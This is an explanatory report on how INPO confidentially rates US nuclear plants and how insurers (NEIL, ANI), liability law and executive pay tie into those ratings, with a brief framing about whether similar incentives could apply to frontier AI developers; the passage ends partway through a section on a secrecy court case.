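# INPO's confidential nuclear plant ratings, insurance terms and executive pay, and whether AI developers could face the same incentives

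## The nuclear industry's reviewer and its insurers

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private, non-profit organization in Atlanta through which the companies that run US nuclear power plants review one another's work. Its teams visit each plant, and INPO then gives the plant a confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that belongs to the plants' owners, includes conditions about INPO membership and the lowest grade in its policies. Some utilities have also tied their executives' bonuses to INPO measures.

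The arrangement is relevant outside the power industry because it adds private financial pressure to government regulation. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also deal with insurers, investors and the board members who set executive pay. Whether those parties could press AI developers to be careful in the same way depends on how the nuclear arrangement works and how strongly it influences plant operators.

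### INPO

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The president appointed a commission to investigate, and its work helped persuade the utilities to set up INPO later that year. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the arrangement as self-regulation through peer review. The utilities reasoned that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. As INPO's *Learn About Us* puts it, "the reputation of one affects the reputation of many".

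Every organization licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since INPO's founding. There were 27 of these members in 2007, and INPO has more recently counted 22. Companies that own a share of a plant without running it can be associate members, and manufacturers and engineering firms take part in some programs. In July 2026, INPO admitted its first developer of advanced reactors, TerraPower, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

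The member utilities that INPO reviews also govern it. Each year they elect its board of directors, which in 2007 consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The board elects INPO's chief executive and approves the dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. Dues supplied most of INPO's $81.6 million budget in 2007. An advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the nuclear industry, meets from time to time to offer a wider view.

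Much of the staff comes from the members too. INPO has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). In 2007 such loans typically lasted 18 to 24 months. Utilities also lend working specialists for single visits, and lent more than 600 in 2006. A plant manager under review therefore faces people who do the same job elsewhere, know where to look, and will soon be reviewed themselves. That could make them frank or lenient, and INPO's structure alone is not enough to tell which.

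Besides evaluating plants, INPO accredits training programs, circulates lessons from equipment failures and mishaps, and sends help to plants that need it. It writes its evaluation standards with the industry, and they often exceed legal requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, oversees compliance with the law.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it can embarrass a member's management in stages. If a member ignores its findings or keeps performing badly, INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the member's chief executive, and then with the member's board of directors. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership. As of 2007 INPO had never needed to do this, but it expected that a suspension would seriously affect a utility's ability to keep operating, partly because the utility would have trouble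 getting insurance. If a utility has not reported a defect that federal rules require someone to report, INPO must also make sure the NRC is told.

INPO points to its own figures, which show a large improvement in plant performance since it was founded. In the early 1980s a typical US plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent, and most plants went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. The improvement is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of it was due to INPO. The NRC was also tightening its requirements after Three Mile Island, and plants had a financial reason to fix problems even without a reviewer, because they earn more when they run more of the time.

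### Premiums, deductibles and moral hazard

Some insurance vocabulary is necessary before going further, and it is easiest to pick up from an example with invented numbers.

Suppose ten companies own one plant each, and each plant has a 1 in 100 chance every year of an accident that costs its owner $200 million. The companies set up a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Each company pays the mutual a yearly premium and agrees to bear the first $20 million of any loss itself, an amount called the deductible. The mutual would then pay the remaining $180 million after an accident. With a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, this costs the mutual an average of $1.8 million per plant per year, so a premium of $2 million covers the expected losses and leaves a little for running costs.

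Now suppose a better maintenance program, at $500,000 a year, would cut the chance of an accident in half, to 1 in 200. An owner without insurance should buy it, because removing a half-percent chance of losing $200 million is worth $1 million a year. An owner with insurance would lose only the $20 million deductible in an accident, so the program is worth $100,000 a year to that owner, less than it costs. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss.

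Owning a tenth of the mutual insurer helps only a little. The owner eventually pays a tenth of the $180 million, and avoiding that is worth another $90,000 a year. This brings the total to $190,000, still well short of $500,000. The other nine owners get the remaining $810,000 of benefit, so they have a strong reason to care how the tenth runs its plant, and a reason to want it inspected.

The mutual could raise the deductible, but in this example the deductible would have to reach about $90 million before the program paid for itself, and at that level the policy would cover little more than half the loss. Without losing money, it could instead lower the premium of owners who adopt the program by up to $900,000 a year. Or it could refuse to insure owners who don't adopt it. The discount and the refusal both require the insurer to tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, which is expensive,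 but INPO's teams already do this for other reasons.

Unlike the owner in the example, a real owner also fears losing its license, revenue and reputation, none of which an insurance policy fully replaces, so its incentive to take care is stronger than the arithmetic suggests. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, compared liability and property premiums with key measures of nuclear safety at actual plants and found a relationship between them. This could be because insurance made plants safer, or because plants became safer for other reasons and insurers then charged them less.

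### Liability to the public

Two organizations insure US nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of commercial insurance companies, covers other people's injuries, illnesses, and property damage, as well as the living expenses of families who have to evacuate. NEIL covers the plant owner's losses.

ANI's business depends on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) gives two motives for the law. Congress wanted money to be available for victims, and wanted private companies to build reactors, which they were reluctant to do while a single accident could bring unlimited claims. The act therefore requires owners to have cover and limits what they can owe.

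The cover comes in two layers. First, the owner buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site from ANI, the only pool that sells it. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a background paper from July 2025, puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site for that year. The second layer applies if claims exceed $500 million. The owner of every participating reactor in the country then owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors taking part, this layer provides up to about $15 billion. A court can add a 5 percent surcharge, and the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (May 2026) gives a total of roughly $16.3 billion for one accident.

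That total also caps the industry's liability. If damages exceed it, Congress has to decide whether to provide more relief. In return for the cap, owners gave up most of their defenses. The plant's operator bears all economic liability, and victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

The second layer gives every owner a direct financial stake in the safety of every other owner's plant. The limit weakens that stake, because no owner pays for the part of a catastrophe above $16.3 billion. No accident has yet drawn on the second layer or reached the limit. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, when the first layer was $140 million. All claims under nuclear liability policies from 1957 to 2024 came to about $507 million.

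### The owner's own losses

An accident can ruin a plant's owner financially without harming anyone outside the fence. The reactor is wrecked, the site has to be cleaned up, and the company must buy or forgo the electricity it would have generated. NEIL insures these losses, which INPO's *our Partners* lists as property damage, site decontamination and decommissioning, and the cost of supply interruptions.

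NEIL dates from 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. According to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), its first policies covered accidental outages and "excess" property damage, the part of a loss above what another policy covers. It moved to Delaware in 1988 and absorbed Nuclear Mutual Limited in 1997.

Nuclear plant owners must buy property insurance. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that a utility might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own reactor, so it made on-site insurance compulsory under 10 CFR 50.54(w). It raised the required amount in August 1987. Owners must now carry $1.06 billion for each reactor site or whatever amount is generally available from private sources, whichever is less (Federal Register, 2016). If insurers as a group offered only $700 million, an owner could meet the requirement by carrying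 that amount.

In 2026 the regulations also contained a parallel rule for plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of provisions. The eCFR's *Insurance required to stabilize and decontaminate plant following an accident* keeps the $1.06 billion and the "whichever is less", and adds the option of an amount based on the estimated cost of cleaning up that particular plant. The owner must take "reasonable steps" to obtain insurance at reasonable cost, or show that it has equivalent protection of its own. An owner whose cover falls below the minimum has 60 days to take all reasonable steps to restore it. This is softer than a flat ban on running a reactor without insurance, which affects what an insurer's refusal could do to a plant.

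The Part 53 rule is stricter about how the insurance money is spent. Once the estimated cost of an accident at the plant passes a tenth of the required minimum ($106 million for an owner who must carry the full $1.06 billion), the insurance must pay first for making the reactor safe and then for decontaminating the site. The owner and its creditors can draw only on money the NRC has not reserved for that work. Neither rule requires an owner to insure its lost output, so utilities buy that part of NEIL's cover voluntarily.

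Utilities can buy the compulsory part of their property insurance only from NEIL. The NRC names it as the only provider, and AM Best, a credit rating agency that specializes in insurers, judged in June 2026 that NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities. The commercial insurers carry some of the risk indirectly. ANI's *Insurance* describes a program in which ANI reinsures NEIL, taking over part of the largest losses in exchange for part of the premium. But the utility's contract is with NEIL, so NEIL decides the terms on which a US plant can insure itself.

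In the same assessment, AM Best confirmed NEIL's financial strength rating of A ("Excellent") and its long-term credit rating of "a+", and raised the outlook for both from stable to positive. It placed NEIL's balance sheet in its strongest category. It rated operating performance "marginal", although NEIL's insurance business makes a surplus in most years before it returns money to its members.

NEIL aims to hold enough money to survive two accidents that each exhaust a policy's limit. If its funds ran short, it could stop those payments to members and charge them a retrospective premium, an extra payment that a mutual may demand after a loss. NEIL can charge a member up to ten times its annual premium in this way. In the invented example, a mutual with $100 million in hand and $180 million to pay would be $80 million short, and each of its ten members would owe $8 million, four times its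 annual premium. NEIL has never made such a demand, but it prepares for one by requiring every member to keep an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral.

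## How INPO rates a plant

INPO produces two measures that could help an insurer tell careful owners from careless ones. The plant rating, from 1 to 5, is INPO's judgment after its evaluators visit. The performance index is a score calculated from the plant's operating data. People often confuse the two, but they can differ. If a reactor runs for a year without a fault while its managers let standards slip, its index for that year would be excellent, but its rating could be poor.

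### The evaluation

INPO's evaluators judge a plant against written "performance objectives and criteria", which describe a level of performance that INPO considers difficult to sustain. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. It had completed more than 1,200 evaluations by 2010, or more than 16 per plant, according to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012).

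According to INPO's 2007 description of the process, evaluators first study the plant's records, partly for signs of a weak safety culture, meaning that staff and leaders do not put nuclear safety first. A team of about 15 to 20 people then visits the plant. Senior reactor operators and specialists from other utilities and the host utility join the team, as does an industry executive who acts as an adviser.

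The team examines six areas of work: operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. It also looks at matters that no single department controls, such as how the plant schedules repairs and whether it learns from its mistakes. Evaluators watch operators handle exercises in a control room simulator and, if the timing allows, watch a refueling, a startup or a shutdown. The team's manager concentrates on the plant's leaders. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

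At the end, the team briefs the utility's chief executive. It presents the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement", which are documented gaps between the plant's practice and INPO's standard. It also passes on impressions that it cannot fully document, hoping the utility will act before a real problem develops. The chief executive hears the grade privately at this meeting.

The utility then answers each area for improvement in writing and commits to specific fixes, which INPO includes in the final report. The next team checks whether the fixes worked. INPO also counts how many findings in a new evaluation resemble those in the previous one, a simple test of whether plants solve their problems or only respond to them on paper.

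INPO conducts other reviews between full evaluations. Utilities with several plants ask it to evaluate their headquarters every four to six years. INPO made 54 "review visits" in 2006. Each covered a narrow technical subject, such as steam generators or transformers, and took a week of preparation and a week on site. Evaluators can use the results in the next full evaluation.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international body the industry formed after the Chernobyl accident, reviews each US plant in place of INPO about every six years. Its method is similar, but its teams include evaluators from abroad. WANO also gives the plant a confidential number. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), this number compares the plant's safety with that of plants worldwide.

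### What the grades mean

The grade began as a by-product of a 1983 workshop for chief executives. INPO prepared a set of indicators on each plant for the workshop, mostly about how much the plant took part in INPO's programs. One indicator assessed the plant's overall performance, based on INPO's evaluations and the judgment of its team managers and senior management. INPO's board then approved an assessment of this kind after every evaluation, and INPO later turned the assessment into a number. INPO says utility managers wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with its standards.

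In its 2007 account, INPO defines only the ends of the scale. A 1 means "Excellent", and a 5 means the plant's margin to nuclear safety, the distance between its normal condition and a dangerous one, is substantially reduced. Plants with a 1 or a 2 typically have strong, self-critical leaders and very reliable equipment, and they use training to improve. Plants with a 3 or a 4 may have leaders who set low standards, widespread equipment problems, weak daily operations or staff who lack basic knowledge in several areas.

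INPO keeps raising the standard behind these descriptions. It says the number of plants rated 1 or 2 stayed roughly constant over the years even as the standard rose. The same performance that earned a plant a 2 in 1990 might therefore have earned it a 3 in 2007. This means the grade can be used to compare plants at a given time, but not to measure whether the whole industry has become safer.

In 2007 INPO also said that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. Perhaps no plant deserved one, since INPO tries to step in well before that point. It puts a plant into a "special focus" category if the plant performs poorly over several evaluations or declines sharply between two of them, and a board of industry and INPO executives then reviews the plant's progress on a fixed schedule. Or perhaps evaluators hesitate to give a 5 because its insurance consequences are so damaging to the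 owner.

### Continuous monitoring

INPO now relies less on the two-year cycle than it did in 2007. Since about 2023, all the plants it oversees have reported the same data, and INPO watches the figures between visits. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, told Gallier that INPO sorts plants into four categories by how closely it needs to engage with them. Just under 70 percent are in "monitoring", the category with the least engagement, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. These figures include plants outside the United States, because INPO's Atlanta headquarters also houses a regional center of WANO.

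WANO has been adopting a similar system with INPO's help. The system combines quarterly reports on seven areas, including maintenance, engineering and organizational effectiveness, with WANO's usual visits, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. Camacho reports that INPO has also kept its site visits.

Place did not say how the four categories relate to the grades from 1 to 5. A plant in the "monitoring" category presumably has a good grade, but INPO could move a plant between categories based on a few months of data, without waiting for a team to visit. Anyone who writes a grade into a contract would want to know whether the grade or the category now determines how INPO treats a plant.

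### The performance index

INPO's performance index combines measurements of how reliably the reactor runs, whether its safety systems are ready for use, how often workers are injured, how much radiation they receive and how well the plant controls its water chemistry. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, lists these components but not their weights.

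A closely related index, WANO's Nuclear Performance Index, is easier to examine. Ontario Power Generation (OPG) uses it to compare the two Canadian plants it runs, Darlington and Pickering, with others. OPG's *2024 Nuclear Benchmarking Report* (2024) calls the index "INPO sponsored" and defines it as a weighted composite of ten indicators. The definition omits the weights, but the report lists the result that earns full marks on each indicator.

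Here is how such a score works for a hypothetical plant with one 1,000-megawatt reactor. Running at full power all year, the reactor could produce 8,760,000 megawatt-hours. A planned refueling takes 760 hours and reduces output by 760,000 megawatt-hours. Later, a faulty valve causes an automatic shutdown, and the repair takes 120 hours and reduces output by another 120,000 megawatt-hours.

The capability factor is the share of its possible output that the plant was able to produce. Here it is 7,880,000 divided by 8,760,000, or 90.0 percent. The forced loss rate is the share of output lost unexpectedly, after excluding planned outages. Here it is 120,000 divided by 8,000,000, or 1.5 percent. The reporting form in *Unit Capability Factor* (2024), from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), collects the same kinds of data. The reactor ran for 7,880 hours and had one automatic shutdown,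 or 0.89 shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation.

The full-marks values in the table are the real ones for OPG's reactors. Everything else is invented, including the equal weights of 10 points per indicator. In the example, points for results short of full marks fall in a straight line, reaching zero at a capability factor of 80 percent, a forced loss rate of 5 percent, or 1.5 automatic shutdowns.

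| Indicator | Full marks | Invented plant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability factor | 92% or more | 90.0% | 8.3 |
| Forced loss rate | 1% or less | 1.5% | 8.8 |
| Automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours | 0.5 or fewer | 0.89 | 6.1 |
| Emergency cooling injection, time unavailable | 2% or less | 0.5% | 10 |
| Backup feedwater supply, time unavailable | 2% or less | 0.4% | 10 |
| Emergency electric power, time unavailable | 2.5% or less | 1.0% | 10 |
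| Radioactivity from leaking fuel, microcuries per gram of coolant | 0.0005 or less | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Radiation dose of all workers together, person-rem per reactor | 80 or less | 60 | 10 |
| Water chemistry (1.00 is the best possible) | 1.01 or less | 1.00 | 10 |
| Accidents that keep staff from their normal work, per 200,000 hours worked | 0.20 or fewer | 0.10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **93.2** |

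Without the faulty valve, the plant would have scored 99.4. One shutdown took about six points off its score because it lowered three indicators at once. By contrast, the plant's emergency power could have been out of service for up to 219 hours that year (2.5 percent of the time) without lowering its score.

The index has been popular with researchers because few other numbers cover the whole fleet. *The nuclear industry's transition to risk-informed regulation and operation* (Kadak and Matsuo, 2007) used INPO's indicators to measure safety at utilities that had begun to plan their operations around estimates of accident risk, and found that the indicators improved dramatically. The paper also averaged the index across US plants, and Taylor and Wolak report that this average almost doubled from 1995 to 2004.

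That large change has several possible causes. Taylor and Wolak note that the number of companies operating US plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by the time they wrote, as experienced operators took over plants from smaller ones. Some state regulators let owners earn more if their plants ran more of the time, and new wholesale markets paid owners for whatever they could sell. These changes gave owners reasons to increase output, which directly raises the index. The result is good evidence that plants ran better in 2004 than in 1995. Whether safety improved as much depends on how closely it is linked to reliability.

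### Reliability as a stand-in for safety

OPG classes seven of the index's ten indicators as safety measures and the other three (capability factor, forced loss rate and water chemistry) as reliability measures. This count does not support the objection that the index rewards a plant for producing electricity and calls the result safety.

Actual scores strengthen the objection. In 2023 both of OPG's plants had full marks on all seven safety indicators, so the whole gap between their overall scores, 89.4 for Darlington and 82.8 for Pickering, came from reliability and chemistry. Pickering had a lower capability factor (80.3 percent against 90.5) and worse water chemistry, although Darlington had the higher forced loss rate (5.0 percent against 2.3). A manager at either plant could raise its score only by improving reliability or chemistry, because further safety improvements would earn no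 more points.

The definitions can even discourage caution. An outage generally counts as planned only if the plant schedules it at least four weeks ahead. Suppose engineers find a pump vibrating too much. If managers shut the reactor down the next morning to inspect it, the lost output counts as a forced loss. If they keep running and schedule the repair for next month, it counts as planned, and the forced loss rate does not change. The capability factor falls either way. Good managers would still shut down the next morning, but their plant would score worse on the index.

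Electricity prices can push in the same direction. Taylor and Wolak put the running cost of a nuclear plant at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the usual wholesale price at $50 to $60, but in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant takes in $3 million an hour, and its owner might be tempted to keep running a reactor that it would ordinarily shut down for a safety check. Taylor and Wolak worry most about aging plants that sell at market prices, since a utility whose regulator sets its prices gains little from a price spike.

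The industry replies that reliability and safety have the same causes. Good maintenance reduces breakdowns, so a plant produces more electricity and has fewer sudden shutdowns, each of which carries some risk because the safety systems have to work. Shutdowns are also expensive. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple one costs about $10 million.

NEI tested the argument with the NRC's own computer models of six common plant designs. These models estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor's core. NEI ran each model with current data on equipment failures and on the events that can start an accident, then again with data from before the changes of the 1990s, and changed nothing else. The estimated frequency of core damage was 2.7 to 6.8 times lower with the current data in all six cases. For one widespread Westinghouse design, it fell from about once in 10,000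 years of operation to about once in 69,000. Most of the improvement came from fewer events that could start an accident, and the rest came from more reliable equipment. Equipment spent slightly more time out of service for maintenance.

This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the index measures only output. The same kind of improvement that raised the index over those decades also lowered the estimated risk of a serious accident. The test used the regulator's models and data, although a trade association ran it. But it compares the whole fleet at two times, decades apart, so it does not show that a plant with an index of 95 is safer this year than a plant with an index of 90.

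NEI also notes that the models assume each plant complies fully with the regulations. A plant where people have stopped reporting problems would look fine in the model, and possibly in the index too, until something broke. INPO's evaluators look for this problem, and INPO made safety culture a larger part of its standards after the 2002 discovery of serious damage to the reactor vessel at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant. A rating based on judgment has a clear advantage here over a calculated score, provided the evaluators are willing to use that judgment.

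### When most plants score near the top

As plants improve, the index becomes less useful for distinguishing between them. In each year from 2004 to 2018, between 93 and 98 percent of US reactors met the industry's goal for the availability of three standby safety systems, according to NEI. By about 2019, a plant at the 25th percentile of INPO's index scored higher than the median plant had in 2006.

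The remaining differences between plants are partly luck. US reactors now have fewer than 50 sudden shutdowns a year, automatic and manual combined, or about one for every two reactors. If every reactor were equally well run and shutdowns happened at random, around 60 percent of reactors would have none in a given year and 40 percent would have at least one. An index for that year would rank the lucky reactors above the unlucky ones. OPG averages its results over two or three years, which reduces the effect of luck, but the margins are narrow. Among the Canadian-designed reactors OPG compares itself with, the top-quartile and bottom-quartile thresholds were less than seven points apart.

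The NRC's public assessments have the same problem. The NRC sorts plants into five columns, and those in the first receive only routine inspections. About 75 percent of plants were in the first column when the system began in 2000, and all of them were at the end of 2019.

INPO has tried several remedies. The industry sets new goals for the indicators every five years to make full marks harder to get. INPO has also added new measures, including one that tracks output lost while a plant is supposed to be running. In its ten-year strategy from 2020, INPO set out to halve the number of "consequential events", which are incidents that could lead to more serious ones. Place told Gallier that the industry has beaten its target every year. Counting these events comes closer to measuring safety than counting megawatt-hours does, but it depends on plants reporting them honestly.

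The goal of having 90 percent of plants in "monitoring", the best category, is harder to assess. Even if nearly every plant is in that category, the ratings still identify the few that aren't, which may be all an insurer needs. But INPO both sets the target and rates the plants, so it could meet the target through better plant performance or more lenient ratings. Place says that INPO uses objective measures to show that performance has improved, which limits how lenient it could be.

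### Whether members can grade one another harshly

INPO's founders saw the danger of letting the industry run its own reviewer and at first wanted directors from outside the industry. Executives of the member utilities became the directors instead, on the argument that utilities would not accept the authority of an outside board.

INPO's early reports suggest that this affected what its evaluators were willing to write. INPO used to send each plant's evaluation to the whole industry. Joseph Rees read dozens of these reports for a 1994 book on INPO. According to Taylor and Wolak, he found the wording so tactful that he thought the evaluators were "pulling their punches". He thought this was because chief executives were nervous about what could happen if frank criticism circulated. INPO later sent the reports only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, said in 2010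 that this had made discussions more candid.

Place gave Gallier a different answer, saying that the chief executives on INPO's board "expect us to be demanding of their performance". This is plausible because a chief executive may want leniency for the company's own plant but has good reason to want other companies' plants graded strictly. The chief executives also learn one another's grades at a closed annual meeting, so a company's rivals would see if it got a lenient grade.

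The best-known example of INPO's harshness is its treatment of Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. As Taylor and Wolak tell it, INPO's evaluators found that managers there would not enforce standards and that headquarters did not support the necessary changes. A year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met the company's leaders in private, but the next evaluation still found many faults. INPO then assembled an industry panel, which criticized the company's senior managers so severely that the board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant improved.

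Peach Bottom shows that INPO can be hard on a member, though in this case it took several rounds of evaluation. Philadelphia Electric's board was already under heavy pressure from the NRC, which had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. It is hard to say what INPO's panel would have achieved against a company whose reactors were still running and earning money.

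INPO has handled a similar problem differently in training, where a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether a plant's programs deserve accreditation. At least three of the five members who sit on each case come from outside the nuclear utilities. INPO reported that in 2006 the board considered 160 programs and put 12 of them, at two plants, on six months' probation. Both plants had to invest in substantial corrections before the board renewed their accreditation. By contrast, INPO's own staff and management decide the plant rating.

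## Who may see the ratings

INPO does not publish its grades or the evaluation reports behind them, so the public cannot check whether its staff grade plants fairly. A few parties besides the plant's owner do see either the grades or the reports.

| Party | Evaluation report | Grade from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's owner | Receives it | Hears it from INPO in private |
| Other chief executives | Received it in INPO's early years | See it at a closed annual meeting |
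| NRC | Staff may read it but do not keep a copy | Unclear |
| NEIL | Received it in 1991 | Must hear from the owner about a 5 |
| ANI | Did not receive it in 1991 | Unclear |
| Investors and the public | See it only after a leak or an official release | See it only if the owner reveals it or someone leaks it |

The 1991 entries come from *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. It names NEIL as a recipient but also lists it among the insurers that received nothing, apparently by mistake. It is unclear whether ANI sees INPO's reports today.

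### From circulated reports to a closed meeting

Joseph Rees found INPO's evaluations very tactful, but INPO originally circulated them to shame poor performers. Taylor and Wolak do not say when INPO restricted them to each plant's owner. In 1991 the GAO described the recipients as "member utilities", which could mean that every member received every report or that each received only its own.

INPO still shames poor performers, but now in a closed meeting. Taylor and Wolak reproduce an account of the annual meeting that a chief executive gave to Rees in an interview. INPO's president, Zack Pate, showed slides of the latest grades with each utility's name. He started with the utilities graded 1, whose executives got praise and a plaque. Executives of utilities graded 2 felt good too, and those from utilities graded 3 sat quietly. A frank discussion of the problems at utilities graded 4 and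 5 then left their executives "rather uneasy to say the least". The chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" and said it was the only time the executives learned how their peers ranked.

Attendance is mandatory, according to a 2010 Claims Journal news report, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. Executives whose plants perform poorly must explain to the others what went wrong and what they plan to do. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately".

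Only the company that runs the plant therefore receives the frank details, while all the companies receive the rating. Sharing the rating does little to discourage employees from speaking frankly, because nobody can tell from it which employee told the evaluators what. But a chief executive who suspects that a competitor's rating is too generous cannot read the evidence behind it.

### What the NRC reads

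In 1990 the NRC told a member of the public that INPO did not have to submit its findings to the agency. NRC inspectors could read the evaluations at the plants, but until August of that year they largely decided for themselves whether to do so.

The NRC changed this after a dispute over Seabrook, a new plant in New Hampshire. Citizens' groups had obtained INPO's reports on the plant, and a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had granted a full-power license without reviewing some of them. The NRC replied that it had not needed to, because its rules already required the owner to report serious problems. It still began requiring its senior inspector at each plant to read every INPO evaluation, compare it with the NRC's own results and check that the owner had reported any significant safety problem. According to the GAO, inspectors could not take the evaluations away, copy them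 or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO keeps a similar arrangement. NRC inspectors and managers can read evaluations at the plant, and managers can also read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. NRC observers can accompany an evaluation team if the utility agrees. The agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC can depart from it when its duties require. A newer version took effect in September 2013, according to a translation by JANSI (2016), a Japanese nuclear safety body. The two organizations still exchange information privately, and they scheduled a closed session on INPO's confidential information for August 2026, according to the NRC's *2026 Annual Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)/ U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* meeting notice.

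The 2007 agreement covers the reports but does not mention the ratings, so it does not show whether NRC staff learn them. In the GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025), INPO officials said they give the NRC information on the performance of individual plants, which could include the ratings.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds. It does not cover a report that the agency's inspector reads at the plant and hands back, because the agency does not hold that report.

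### The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy argue that people speak frankly to evaluators only in confidence, that plants need frank criticism to improve, and that pressure from other chief executives can replace public pressure.

INPO officials told the GAO that publication would make utilities and their employees less open. There is surprisingly little evidence for this claim, considering how much depends on it. Rees's account supports it up to a point, but the reports he read went only to the industry, and evaluators had softened them because they were worried about chief executives. This is good evidence that a wider audience changes what evaluators write, but much weaker evidence that publication would stop a control room operator from talking to them.

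Publishing only the grade would not expose anyone's remarks, but evaluators who expect a 4 to appear in the local newspaper might give a milder 3 instead. The case for hiding the grade too therefore depends more on keeping evaluators willing to give bad grades than on encouraging employees to speak openly.

The claim that plants need frank criticism is easier to accept. INPO added that a utility under public attack would become defensive and aim only for the legal minimum. INPO's reports also focus on where plants fall short of a standard of excellence, so an outsider could mistake a good plant for a dangerous one.

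Critics reply that frank reports are useful only if someone acts on them. In an April 1990 letter in the NRC's files, a citizens' coalition near the Nine Mile Point plant in New York wrote that the leaked Seabrook reports described many problems the NRC had not addressed in licensing. Some affected crucial safety systems, and the company had admitted that it would fix many of the problems only after the plant was running at full power. The coalition argued that INPO was doing the NRC's work and should publish its reports, as the NRC did.

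The licensing process made secrecy a bigger obstacle for critics. An NRC licensing board generally considered only the issues that a plant's opponents raised. The owner had to disclose an INPO finding if it was relevant to one of those issues, but opponents could hardly raise a problem they did not know about. NRC staff reviewed the rest of the application.

In 1993 the consumer group Public Citizen obtained a much larger set of INPO's documents. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group compared 56 of them with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems in all eight areas INPO evaluated. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor published a range of these problems.

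Two years earlier, the GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC staff told the GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors already knew about the serious ones. The two conclusions could both be right, because INPO's standards exceed the legal requirements and many of its criticisms therefore concern things the NRC had no reason to pursue. Outsiders would need both organizations' reports to tell a harmless difference from a hazard the NRC missed, and they normally have only the NRC's.

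The most doubtful claim is that chief executives can fully substitute for public pressure. The annual meeting clearly affects them, and Taylor and Wolak recount that Walter McCarthy of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". They share the public's interest in preventing an accident, but they also have an interest in keeping smaller problems out of the news. The citizens' letter in the NRC's files quotes an INPO memorandum that defends secrecy because "public and/or political pressure" might push the NRC to act on INPO's evaluations, which is what the critics wanted.

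Secrecy also affected what the NRC told the public. The GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public warning about a technical problem because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC was issuing about 90 such notices a year. In one case, poor maintenance and training had contributed to a loss of outside power at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. INPO told other utilities about the wider lesson, but people living near their plants weren't told. The GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. Under the 2007 agreement, the NRC can consider an INPO warning when deciding whether to issue its own, but cannot decide on that basis alone.

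In 1982 the NRC cut back its special team inspections of plant management, from 10 in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar and more comprehensive work. NRC staff who had accompanied INPO's teams thought the evaluations were effective. The cutback may have been good for safety, but it moved some of the scrutiny from a public agency to a private organization.

### Critical Mass

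The main court decision protecting INPO's secrecy concerned its event reports, which analyze mishaps at plants and warn other operators, rather than its evaluations. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for the event reports in 1984. The NRC had these reports, though not the evaluations, and refused to release them. It cited Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers confidential commercial information.

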